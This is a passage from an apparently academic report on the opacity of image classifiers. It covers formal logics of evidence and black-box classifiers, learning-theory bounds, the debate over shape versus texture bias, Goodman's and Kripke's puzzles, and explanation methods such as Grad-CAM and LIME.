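However, R(wolf) is false at w′, so {w′} is evidence *against* R(wolf), and in this model the user believes that the process doesn't handle the wolf in this way. In the story she has no idea how it handles the wolf. A model with three worlds, w, u and v, fits her better. Her evidence sets are {w, u, v} and {w, u}, R(cat) is true at w and u, and R(wolf) is true only at w. She then has evidence for R(cat), since it is true throughout {w, u}. She has no evidence for R(wolf), since it is false at u, and none against it, since it is true at w, so she neither believes nor disbelieves it.

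### One account for each picture, or one for all

The procedure condition, ∀x □R(x), requires the user to have evidence for each picture, but the evidence can differ from picture to picture. Swapping ∀x and □ gives □∀x R(x), which requires her to have a single piece of evidence that covers every picture.

Suppose the web page's classifier has three versions, w, u and v, and the cat and the wolf are the only pictures. R(cat) is true only in u, and R(wolf) is true only in v. One engineer says that the page runs u, and the other says that it runs v, so the user's evidence sets are {w, u, v}, {u} and {v}.

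She has evidence for R(cat), because it is true throughout {u}, and for R(wolf), because it is true throughout {v}. So ∀x □R(x) holds. □∀x R(x) would require both to be true throughout a single evidence set. It fails because R(wolf) is false in {u}, R(cat) is false in {v}, and each is false somewhere in {w, u, v}.

In fact there is no world in which both are true, so she knows that her two explanations can't both be right. She still meets the procedure condition. She meets the output condition as well, because each result is true in the world that one of her scenarios points to, and that is enough for her not to disbelieve it. If she also hasn't ruled out the correct descriptions of the two animals, the classifier counts as transparent to her. (Petrolo and colleagues' explanation of the output condition in words is stricter than their formula. They describe a world that lies in *all* the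 scenarios, and here there isn't one.)

Van Benthem and Pacuit intended □ to behave this way. A person can have evidence for each of two claims without having evidence for their conjunction, because the person still has to combine the evidence. Van Benthem and Pacuit model one round of combining by adding the overlap of any two evidence sets that share a world. Here {u} and {v} share no world, so combining them adds no evidence.

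Even when a joint explanation exists, the user may be unable to reach it from her evidence. Suppose R(cat) and R(wolf) are also both true in w, the actual world. Then both explanations are correct, and therefore compatible. But the evidence sets {u} and {v} still don't overlap, so she can't combine them to reach the joint explanation. Van Benthem and Pacuit give a model with the same structure, which they credit to Dominik Klein.

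Now suppose the engineers say "w or u" and "w or v" instead. The two sets overlap in w, so combining them gives her {w}. Both R(cat) and R(wolf) are true there, and □∀x R(x) now holds. Both engineers are right, so their sets share at least the actual world. In the same way, a user whose evidence is all true can always combine her explanations of any finite number of pictures.

That suggests counting only evidence sets that contain the actual world, a repair that neither paper on opacity proposes. It would also remove a problem in the model for the transparent classifier, where the user's only informative evidence is {w′}. That set leaves out w, the world in which she is supposed to have her justification. Under the current definition, a classifier can be transparent to someone whose account of it is false.

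But even true, combined evidence may be only a list. Suppose the maker sends her a catalogue with two correct entries, one explaining the cat's verdict and one explaining the wolf's. She now meets both conditions for those two pictures, but she has no rule to apply to a third. Even if the domain contained every possible picture, her evidence could still be a catalogue, though an unimaginably long one. Evidence logic can't distinguish having such a catalogue from understanding, because a complete catalogue and a short rule that agree on every picture can leave open the same worlds.

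Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov introduced, might do better. Van Benthem and colleagues explain that its formula t:φ means that a person believes φ and that t is her justification for it. One could then require the same t for the cat, the wolf and every other picture. I suspect one would also have to limit t, since a catalogue can be a justification too. Kubyshkina and Petrolo think their account could be expressed in justification logic, but they leave that for later work.

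### Are the three conditions independent?

Petrolo and colleagues describe input, procedure and output as related but irreducible to one another. This is right for the 2022 version, which has a separate model for the failure of each. In the 2023 version, the conditions for procedure and output both use R, which connects them more closely than the paper acknowledges.

If the user has evidence for R(cat), then R(cat) is true throughout some evidence set X. Adding her other evidence sets to X for as long as they all fit together produces a scenario. Any world that all the sets in the scenario share lies in X, so R(cat) is true there. If the model has finitely many worlds, at least one such world exists, so she can't believe that R(cat) is false. Van Benthem and Pacuit prove more generally that, in finite models, a person who has evidence for a claim doesn't believe its negation.

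Van Benthem and colleagues show that the principle can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. Let the worlds be the whole numbers, and let the evidence sets be "0 or more", "1 or more", "2 or more" and so on. Any finite number of these sets overlap, but no number belongs to all of them, so by the definition of B the user believes everything, including contradictions. Such a user is unrealistic, and all the models in the two papers on opacity are finite.

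So in any finite model, a user who meets the procedure condition also meets the output condition. The 2023 paper's example of a failed output condition illustrates this. R is false of the cat in both worlds, so the user disbelieves R(cat) and has no evidence for it, which means the procedure condition fails too.

The story that goes with this example doesn't fit the output condition. In the story, the classifier labels the cat a dog, and the user disagrees. But R(cat) is a claim about what the classifier does, and she can accept that it returned "dog" while being sure that the animal is a cat. The output condition would fit the story if it used "the label is correct" in place of R. The procedure condition would then no longer guarantee the output condition, because a user can understand how a classifier reached a label that she knows is wrong. This repair isn't in the paper either.

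The formal definition of opacity also contains a slip. A user who enters several pictures lacks justification for the input if she has ruled out the correct description of *any* of them. But Petrolo and colleagues call the classifier opaque only if something goes wrong for *all* of them. Suppose she enters the cat and the wolf, and has evidence of how the process handles both. She has no trouble with the cat, but she is certain that a wolf's nose can never match a dog's, and this wolf's nose does. The classifier isn't transparent to her, because she has ruled out the correct description of the wolf. It isn't opaque either, because nothing is wrong with the cat. If "all" were changed to "some", a classifier would be opaque exactly when it isn't transparent. The paper's examples have only one picture in the input, so the change doesn't affect them.

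### Objections and replies

Even with a corrected output condition, it seems odd to count a wrong verdict as opacity. Someone who has done the algebra for the two-pixel network understands it completely, and learning that one of its labels was wrong wouldn't change that. One could reply that Kubyshkina and Petrolo treat the output as something the user can compare with her existing beliefs. If a verdict surprises her, her account of the process was probably missing something. This defence is reasonable, but it makes surprise a symptom of a gap in her account rather than a separate kind of opacity, and it doesn't cover errors she predicted.

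The output condition can also seem too easy to meet. "Justification" suggests more than the lack of an opinion, but someone who has just heard of the dog classifier and has only the trivial evidence set can meet the condition without having one. She has ruled nothing out, so she doesn't disbelieve R(cat) as long as it is true in some world. She can meet the input condition in the same way, so only the procedure condition could keep her from counting as justified.

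The 2022 version, which required belief, has the opposite fault. A user who understands the classifier very well may know that it often mislabels animals that look like dogs. She should then suspend judgement about whether its label for the wolf is correct, and it would be strange if her caution made the classifier opaque to her. Neither paper gives this argument, but it seems the best reason to prefer the weaker condition.

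The procedure condition may also be too strict, because it covers every picture in the domain. If the user can explain a million verdicts but not the wolf's, the classifier is as opaque to her as to someone who can't explain any. Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept a result of this kind, since they say that most algorithms people use every day are opaque to their users. But the logic doesn't fix which pictures belong to the domain. A shelter that photographs only cats and dogs could leave wolves out, and the classifier might then be transparent to its staff for that use. Transparency would then be relative to a set of pictures as well as to a person and a time. Restricting the domain doesn't help the user who wants to know about the wolf, because it excludes the picture she is asking about.

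The 2023 definition also assumes that the classifier has features a person can recognise, which a trained network may not have. Petrolo and colleagues could correctly reply that, formally, P1, P2 and P3 can stand for any feature, including a number deep inside the network. But this makes the input condition almost trivial, because a user who has never heard of such a number is unlikely to have ruled out any value for it.

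Their treatment of ignorance makes this harder to fix. They suggest that a user might fail the input condition because she is unaware that the classifier looks at the shape of the head. But in the model, she fails because the correct description of the cat is false in every world, so she is certain it is wrong. Someone who has never thought about heads isn't certain of anything about them, so the logic would need a separate way to represent what she is aware of.

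Finally, suppose a user has downloaded the whole network. Her evidence leaves open only worlds in which the classifier has exactly these weights. In all of those worlds, it computes the same values from any given picture, including the photograph of the wolf, and gives that picture the same label. If the features are values that the network computes, a single evidence set therefore settles R(x) for every x. She meets even the stronger condition, □∀x R(x), before running the network, but she can't tell how it will label the wolf until she runs it.

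The difficulty comes from the definition of □, under which a person has evidence for everything her evidence implies, however long it would take her to work it out. Van Benthem and Pacuit admit that their models retain "a whiff of epistemic closure and logical omniscience", and suggest adding a logic of awareness and inference where this matters. It matters a great deal for classifiers, and one remedy would be to count only what the user can work out from her evidence in the time she has, much as Durán and Formanek ask whether a person can check a justification in finite time. A user with the file who had worked through the sums for the cat would then have evidence for R(cat), but not for R(wolf) until she had worked through the sums for the wolf too.

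## How much do known verdicts say about other images?

Evidence logic keeps each piece of a user's evidence separate. A simpler approach is to pool everything she knows and consider which classifiers are compatible with it. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) accordingly defines a black box as a set of classifiers that a person can't tell apart. Each classifier in the set assigns a label to every possible input, and one of them is the actual classifier. If only one is left, the classifier is a white box to her.

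Their logic has two operators, one that ranges over inputs and one that ranges over functions:

- □I φ holds if φ is true of every input, given the actual classifier.
- □F φ holds if φ is true in every compatible classifier, given the actual input.

Let t(dog) mean that the classifier labels the picture "dog". Then □I t(dog) means that it labels every picture "dog", and □F t(dog) means that all the compatible classifiers label this picture "dog". *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) uses the second formula to define knowing a verdict. If even one compatible classifier labels the picture differently, the user doesn't know the picture's verdict.

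The order of the two operators makes no difference, so a user who knows the verdict on each picture knows the whole function. The corresponding swap fails in evidence logic because a person can have evidence for each of two claims without having combined it. Here there is only one set of compatible classifiers, so a user who knows each of two claims also knows that both are true together.

In this logic, as in evidence logic, a person knows everything that follows from what she knows, so it is most useful for someone who knows some verdicts and a few general facts about the classifier, but not its weights.

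### Sixteen kinds of paper

Liu and Lorini's main example is a classifier that accepts or rejects papers submitted to a conference. It looks at four yes/no features: whether a paper is significant, original, clear and anonymous. That makes 16 possible profiles. An author who has submitted a paper knows three things about the classifier:

1. It accepts a paper that has all four features.
2. If it accepts a paper, it also accepts any paper that has the same features and more.
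3. It rejects every paper that isn't anonymous.

The third constraint settles eight profiles and the first settles one, so the author knows 9 of the 16 verdicts. The second constraint settles no verdict by itself, but it greatly reduces the number of classifiers. To count them, it is enough to list the least that an anonymous paper might need:

- nothing more (1 classifier)
- any one of the features on a list of one, two or three (7)
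- any one of the pairs on a list of one, two or three pairs (7)
- either one particular feature or both of the others (3)
- all three (1)

That makes 19. Without the constraints there would be 2^16, or 65,536.

Now suppose the author learns that the classifier accepted a paper that was significant, original and anonymous, but not clear. This rules out five classifiers and leaves 14. It settles no verdict beyond the one she just learned, because the only better paper is the perfect one, whose verdict she already knew.

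A rejection would have been more informative. It would have left five classifiers and settled 13 verdicts, because the classifier would also have to reject the three anonymous papers that are worse than this one. An acceptance is most informative when the paper is weak. If a paper that is original and anonymous but neither significant nor clear is accepted, the author can infer from that single verdict and the second constraint that being original and anonymous is sufficient. That leaves six classifiers and settles 12 verdicts.

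| What the author knows | Compatible classifiers | Verdicts she knows, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 | 0 |
| The three constraints | 19 | 9 |
| Also: significant, original, anonymous paper accepted | 14 | 10 |
| Instead: the same paper rejected | 5 | 13 |
| Instead: original and anonymous is sufficient | 6 | 12 |

Without constraints, each verdict she learns halves the number of compatible classifiers but doesn't settle the verdict on any other paper. After 15 verdicts, two classifiers remain, and they give different verdicts on the sixteenth paper. She can therefore infer one paper's verdict from others only because of the three constraints.

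### Knowing the verdict but no explanation of it

Liu and Lorini use what they call abductive explanations. An abductive explanation of a verdict is a set of the input's features that guarantees the verdict whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be dropped without losing the guarantee. It depends only on the function from inputs to labels. Liu and Lorini (2021) point out in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* that a classifier treated as such a function has nothing between its inputs and its output. Two networks that work differently inside but always give the same labels therefore have the same explanations.

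For a fully known classifier with finitely many inputs, every verdict has an explanation of this kind. A user of a black box may not know any of these explanations. Among the 14 classifiers left after the acceptance, one accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, and another accepts anonymous papers that are significant. The first accepts the paper because it is original and anonymous, and the second because it is significant and anonymous. Being significant, original and anonymous is sufficient in both, but one of the three features is unnecessary in each. No explanation is therefore correct in both, so the author knows that the paper was accepted but not why.

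(In the published example she hasn't yet learned the verdict, so some of the 19 classifiers reject the paper. Learning it doesn't change the result.)

If she then learns that being original and anonymous is sufficient for acceptance, she gets closer to an explanation. In five of the six remaining classifiers, those two features together are an explanation. The sixth accepts every anonymous paper, so anonymity alone is the explanation there. She knows that either both features together or anonymity alone explains the acceptance, but she doesn't know which.

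*Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems* (Lorini, 2022) gives a smaller example. Bob applies for a loan. He has a good salary but no permanent job, he isn't an EU citizen, and the classifier rejects him. He knows that it accepts everyone with a permanent job and rejects everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a good salary. Together with his own rejection, this gives him the verdicts for seven of the eight possible combinations of these features, but not for someone just like him who is an EU citizen.

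If the classifier would also reject an EU citizen without a permanent job, Bob was rejected because he lacks a permanent job. If it would accept that person, Bob was rejected because he has no permanent job and isn't an EU citizen. Bob knows his own verdict, but he also needs to know the other person's to tell which explanation is right. When he learns that the classifier is biased, meaning that citizenship alone sometimes changes its decision, he can rule out the first explanation and conclude that the second is correct.

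The same thing happens with the cat and the wolf. Describe each animal by whether its head, nose and whiskers match a dog's. Suppose the user knows that an animal matching on all three gets "dog", and that an extra match never turns "dog" into "not a dog". As with the papers, 19 classifiers fit. The cat matches on the head alone and got "not a dog", which leaves 13. Suppose the wolf matches on head and nose but not on whiskers. Eight of the 13 label it "dog" and five label it "not a dog". (That doesn't make "dog" more likely, unless she has some reason to think the 13 are equally probable.)

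She explained the cat's verdict by saying that its nose and whiskers don't match. In all 13 classifiers, that is sufficient for "not a dog". Suppose she also knew that this explanation was minimal, so that unmatched whiskers alone would not be enough. Then some animal with unmatched whiskers must get "dog". The wolf matches on everything except whiskers, so it must also get "dog". So if she knew that this was an abductive explanation of the cat's verdict, she would also know the wolf's verdict. She may still know which steps the classifier went through for the cat, as Petrolo and colleagues suppose, but she can't know which of the cat's features were needed without knowing something about other animals.

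### From sixteen papers to 2^784 pictures

The pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible pictures of that size, or about 10^236. Testing a billion of them every second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10^25. The number of possible classifiers with two labels is 2 raised to the power 2^784.

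Most of these pictures look like noise, and nobody cares what label they get, but the problem remains when we leave them out. For any finite list of known verdicts and any photograph of a wolf that isn't on it, we can define a function that matches the actual classifier on every image except that photograph. This function agrees with every known verdict, so the list doesn't determine which label the wolf gets. This is the same situation as with the last two classifiers for the sixteenth paper.

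To infer an untested verdict from known ones, the user needs an assumption about networks and how people train them. One such assumption is that nobody would train a network that differed from another on just one photograph. This is probably true, but it doesn't follow from the verdicts, so it needs its own support.

Monotonicity did this for the papers, but it is plainly false for pixels. If making a pixel brighter could never turn "dog" into "not a dog", a classifier that labelled any picture "dog" would have to label a completely white picture "dog" too. Monotonicity is plausible only for meaningful features, such as originality or a matching nose, and a user who has only the pixels and the labels would first have to find such features.

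Another possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change to a picture changes the score only a little. For the two-pixel network from the first part of the report, the score changes by at most four times the larger of the two pixel changes. The picture with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 has a score of 0.9, which is 0.7 above the threshold for "dog". So every picture whose pixels both lie less than 0.175 from these values also gets "dog". Such a guarantee is called a certificate if it is proved rather than assumed. To work it out, the user needs the score and the limit on how fast it changes. The label alone isn't enough, because a picture labelled "dog" could lie right next to the boundary.

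A third option is to assume that the classifier belongs to a limited class of functions. If it only multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold, then any blend of two pictures labelled "dog" is also labelled "dog". The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed class. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with one small data set, for which what remains uncertain depends on whether one assumes a linear or a quadratic classifier. A narrow class determines more verdicts, but it may not contain the actual classifier, and it is hard to detect when it doesn't. A very broad class avoids this mistake but leaves many more verdicts undetermined.

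### How many verdicts would be enough?

Learning theory quantifies this trade-off. Suppose the user fixes a class of H functions in advance, and the actual classifier is one of them. She draws n pictures independently from some source and learns the classifier's verdicts on them. A function in the class counts as bad if it disagrees with the actual classifier on more than a fraction ε of the pictures from that source.

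A bad function agrees with the classifier on one random picture with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore agrees on all n with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most H bad functions, so the chance that any of them is still compatible after n verdicts is at most H·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

ε = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the known verdicts differs from the actual classifier on at most a fraction ε of the pictures.

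Suppose the user knows that 1,000 bits are enough to describe the classifier, so that H = 2^1000. With 10,000 verdicts and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.07, so any compatible function she picks will predict at least 93% of the classifier's verdicts. If she knows only that the classifier is a base vision transformer, with 86 million weights of 32 bits each, she would need about 38 billion verdicts to bring ε down to 0.05. If she assumes nothing at all, ln H is about 0.7 times the number of possible pictures, so the formula gives no useful bound until she has seen most of them.

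These figures are crude, and researchers have found much tighter bounds than those obtained by simply counting functions. But all such bounds have conditions. Here, the new picture must come from the same source as the known ones, and a user who has only tried pictures of pets hasn't sampled from a source that includes wolves. The bound also limits only the share of wrong predictions, not where they fall. If one picture in a thousand shows a wolf, a function could be wrong about every wolf and still be right 99.9% of the time.

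### Do similar pictures get the same verdict?

In practice, people assume that pictures which look alike will get the same label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They changed the pixels of correctly labelled photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but the network then labelled them wrongly. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. In the most famous one, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon.

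Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by the large number of pixels. A simple classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. Someone could then change every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.016. If someone who knows the weights chooses each direction to raise the score, it rises by about 6. Real networks aren't linear, but many behave almost linearly over such small changes.

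Developers can make a network harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. How much these examples matter to the user depends on whether someone is likely to search for them, since random changes of the same size rarely alter a label. If she photographs the same cat twice, she can reasonably expect the same verdict both times. But she can't conclude that two pictures must get the same verdict because she sees no difference between them.

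She needs a broader notion of similarity for the wolf, because a wolf isn't a slightly altered cat or dog. Two animals may have similar outlines but different fur, or similar fur but different outlines, so it matters whether the classifier relies on outline or fur.

The best-known experiment on this question is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled that one an Indian elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's and 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. When the same architecture was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, the figure rose to 81%. So even a user who knows a classifier's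 architecture can't tell from it whether similar shapes or similar textures will lead to the same verdict.

More recent work has made the original result look less secure. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that these percentages leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all the labels, the networks recognised only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. People's agreement about the textures in the original pictures was also low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for the cleaner pictures that Kim and colleagues made.

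Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used ordinary photographs instead of mixed pictures. They weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disturb shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using large tiles to disrupt the overall outline and small tiles to disrupt local parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces while mostly keeping the edges. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

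| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence a good deal. But shuffling small tiles may damage an image more than smoothing does, in which case the network's accuracy would fall further even if it didn't rely more on shape.

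Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated the ratio of the distance between categories to the spread within them. If that ratio is 3 for the original pictures and 1.5 for the blurred ones, the damage from blurring is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which disturbs shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks kept less of their accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all.

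This comparison is fairer, but a different set of measurements might give a different estimate of the damage, and Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and measurements they used. So in mid-2026 researchers still disagreed about which of two very broad cues convolutional networks rely on more. Researchers agree more about newer designs. At one fixed setting of blur and warp, the vision transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested kept about 84% of their accuracy under either alteration, while the convolutional networks kept 68% and 72%.

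Even a settled answer would help the user only a little. If she knew that the dog classifier relied mostly on texture, she could expect it to treat a wolf much like a husky with similar fur, but she still wouldn't know how similar the fur has to be. She might also expect it to have trouble with a hairless dog.

### Grue and quus

Philosophers discussed a closely related problem long before image classifiers existed. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

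A classifier's known verdicts raise the same difficulty. Let D be the function that labels every picture of a dog "dog" and every other picture "not a dog". Let D* agree with D on every picture tested before today and give the opposite label to all the others. If the classifier has been right every time so far, its verdicts fit D* as well as they fit D.

Goodman showed that we can't reject D* just because its definition mentions testing, which makes it look contrived. His word "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would look contrived, since it would mean grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that people should prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that have already served them well in predictions.

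Preferring entrenched terms may be good advice about emeralds, but it is less helpful with a neural network. "Dog" and "muzzle" are entrenched among people, but the network may have learned to detect collars instead. A user who assumes it detects dogs may then mispredict its verdict on every stray without a collar. She can't rely on simplicity either, because a rule that takes three words in English may take millions of weights to express in pixels.

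Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a deeper doubt. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called quus, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. When the person answers 125 to 68 + 57, a sceptic asks why that answer, rather than 5, fits what the person meant by "plus" in the past. All the earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, and the sceptic argues that nothing in the person's mind or behaviour settles which operation the person meant.

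The dog classifier's weights and code determine which function it computes. The user may be unable to tell D from D*, but the network computes at most one of them, and she can find out how it labels any particular picture by running it. She therefore has limited access to a fact that exists, whereas the sceptic says there is no fact to know.

One of Kripke's points about machines still applies. A physical computer can break down, and its behaviour alone doesn't determine which of its outputs are malfunctions. To identify those, one has to know which program it was supposed to run. Similarly, a classifier's weights determine that a certain image of a wolf is labelled "dog", but not whether the label is a mistake. That depends on whether the developers meant "dog" to include wolves. If they never thought about wolves, there may be no answer until somebody decides.

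## Do explanations help people predict the verdict on a new image?

The user can't tell from known verdicts alone how the dog classifier will label the wolf, so she might also ask for explanations. Software can produce an explanation for almost any single verdict, often by marking the parts of the picture that mattered. But the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what determined the verdict. Even a faithful explanation of the verdict on the cat photograph may not help her predict the verdict on the wolf.

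### Heatmaps and local surrogates

A heatmap colours each region of a picture by how much it contributed to a label. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute one from the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. These are coarse grids that record where in the picture each learned feature responds. Write A_k for the k-th feature map, y for the score of the label in question, and Z for the number of cells in a map. Each map gets a weight:

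α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

The derivative ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) is the rate at which the score rises when the value in that cell rises, so α_k is the average effect of the map's cells on the score. The heatmap is then

heatmap = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k), summed over all maps k

Taking the maximum with 0 removes cells that count against the label.

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each. The first has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) and weight 0.5, and the second has rows (0, 1) and (1, 3) and weight −0.25. The weighted sum has rows (0.5, −0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). Setting the negative values to zero gives a heatmap with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0), which highlights the left half of the picture. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the heatmap has 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretches it over the photograph. For a photograph of a cat next to a dog, the heatmap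 for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the one for "boxer" covers the dog.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image supported a label, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the cat's nose, the user still doesn't know whether the nose's length, colour or outline mattered. The weights α_k also come from derivatives at this particular picture, so they can be different for the wolf.

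A series of heatmaps can suggest a rule that a classifier follows. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network mislabelled several female doctors and male nurses. After the researchers added more of both to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. Someone who had seen the heatmaps could have guessed the verdict on a new photograph of a female doctor, but only if they also knew or suspected that the training pictures had a gender imbalance.

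Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which only needs to run the classifier. LIME divides the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered photograph. It then fits a small linear model, called a local surrogate, that predicts the output from which segments are visible. The fit minimises

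Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², summed over all altered photographs z

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label, g(z) is the surrogate's prediction, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for photographs closer to the original. The surrogate can use only a few segments (ten in the paper's image examples) so that a person can understand it.

Suppose a photograph has two segments, the head and the background. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with both visible, 0.6 with only the head, 0.5 with only the background and 0.2 with neither. A surrogate that starts at 0.2 and adds 0.4 for the head and 0.3 for the background matches all four probabilities. But suppose the classifier gives 0.9 when both segments are visible and 0.1 otherwise. If all four versions of the photograph count equally, the best surrogate of this kind starts at −0.1 and adds 0.4 for each segment. It predicts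 0.7 for the original photograph and 0.3 for the head alone, and it doesn't show that the classifier needs both segments together.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the photograph, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. They also note that some behaviour doesn't depend on segments. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out parts of one won't reveal why.

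LIME's surrogate can't be applied to the picture of the wolf, because its inputs are the segments of the cat photograph. A weight of 0.4 for "segment 7" has no meaning in a picture with different segments. The user has to interpret it as something like "the nose matters", and LIME has no step for checking that interpretation.

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, look for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the same label. Their tool runs the network on 2,000 randomly masked copies of the picture and ranks the pixels by how strongly their visibility correlates with the original label. It then uncovers pixels in that order until the network returns the label again. The result resembles the abductive explanations of Liu and Lorini, but it guarantees the label only when all the other pixels have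 a single background colour, so a cat's head that is enough on a plain background might get a different label on a lawn.

### Counterfactual images, concepts and prototypes

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in an input for its label to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposes searching for an altered input that gets the desired output while staying as close as possible to the original. For images, closeness in pixels isn't enough, because the nearest picture with another label is often an adversarial example that looks identical to the original. Researchers therefore usually restrict the search to realistic pictures, for instance with a network that generates images. The user might then see a version of her cat with a longer muzzle that the classifier labels "dog".

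She has learned one more verdict, and it is useful because she now knows that the label changes somewhere between the two pictures. But the boundary can lie elsewhere for other pictures. The two-pixel network labels the picture with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 "dog", and raising x2 to 0.54 changes the label to "not a dog". Not every picture with x2 at or above 0.54 gets that label, however. A picture with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.55 has a score of 1 − 3·0.55 + 1 = 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so its label is "dog".

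Instead of explaining a finished network, developers can build one whose steps are easier to describe. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, first estimates a list of properties that people have named and labelled in the training pictures, and then calculates the verdict from those estimates alone. Suppose the last step is

score = 2·(long muzzle) + 1·(floppy ears) − 3·(slit pupils)

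and a score above 1 means "dog". This rule, unlike a heatmap, applies to every picture. For a wolf with a long muzzle, upright ears and round pupils, the user would calculate a score of 2 and predict "dog". But the network's own estimate for "long muzzle" could be 0.4, which gives a score of 0.8 and the label "not a dog". So she knows how the properties combine, but not how strongly the network will detect each one.

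*This Looks Like That* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype model that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to score each label. The user can see that a cat's ear resembled a particular ear from the training set. But to predict the verdict on a new picture of a wolf, she would need to judge similarity the way the network calculates it.

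Researchers also look for concepts in networks that weren't designed to use them, for example with the sparse autoencoders described earlier. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation based on such concepts into the concepts, a measure of each one's importance to a verdict, and a description that people can read. A method might find concepts that preserve nearly all the network's information but describe them too poorly for anyone to use.

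Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that, in medicine, models built to be interpretable are a more promising answer to opacity than explanations added afterwards. Opacity concerns him partly because it can prevent people from making sure a model will work beyond the cases developers tested it on. The muzzle example suggests that a readable last step only partly removes this difficulty when the earlier steps are still a neural network.

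### Do heatmaps depend on what the network learned?

Checking whether a heatmap is faithful is difficult because nobody has the correct heatmap to compare it with. Selvaraju and colleagues instead masked patches of 2,510 pictures, measured how much each mask changed the network's score, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the heatmap's. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement, Grad-CAM's agreement was weak, at 0.254, but better than the 0.168 of guided backpropagation, an older method that traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative effects along the way.

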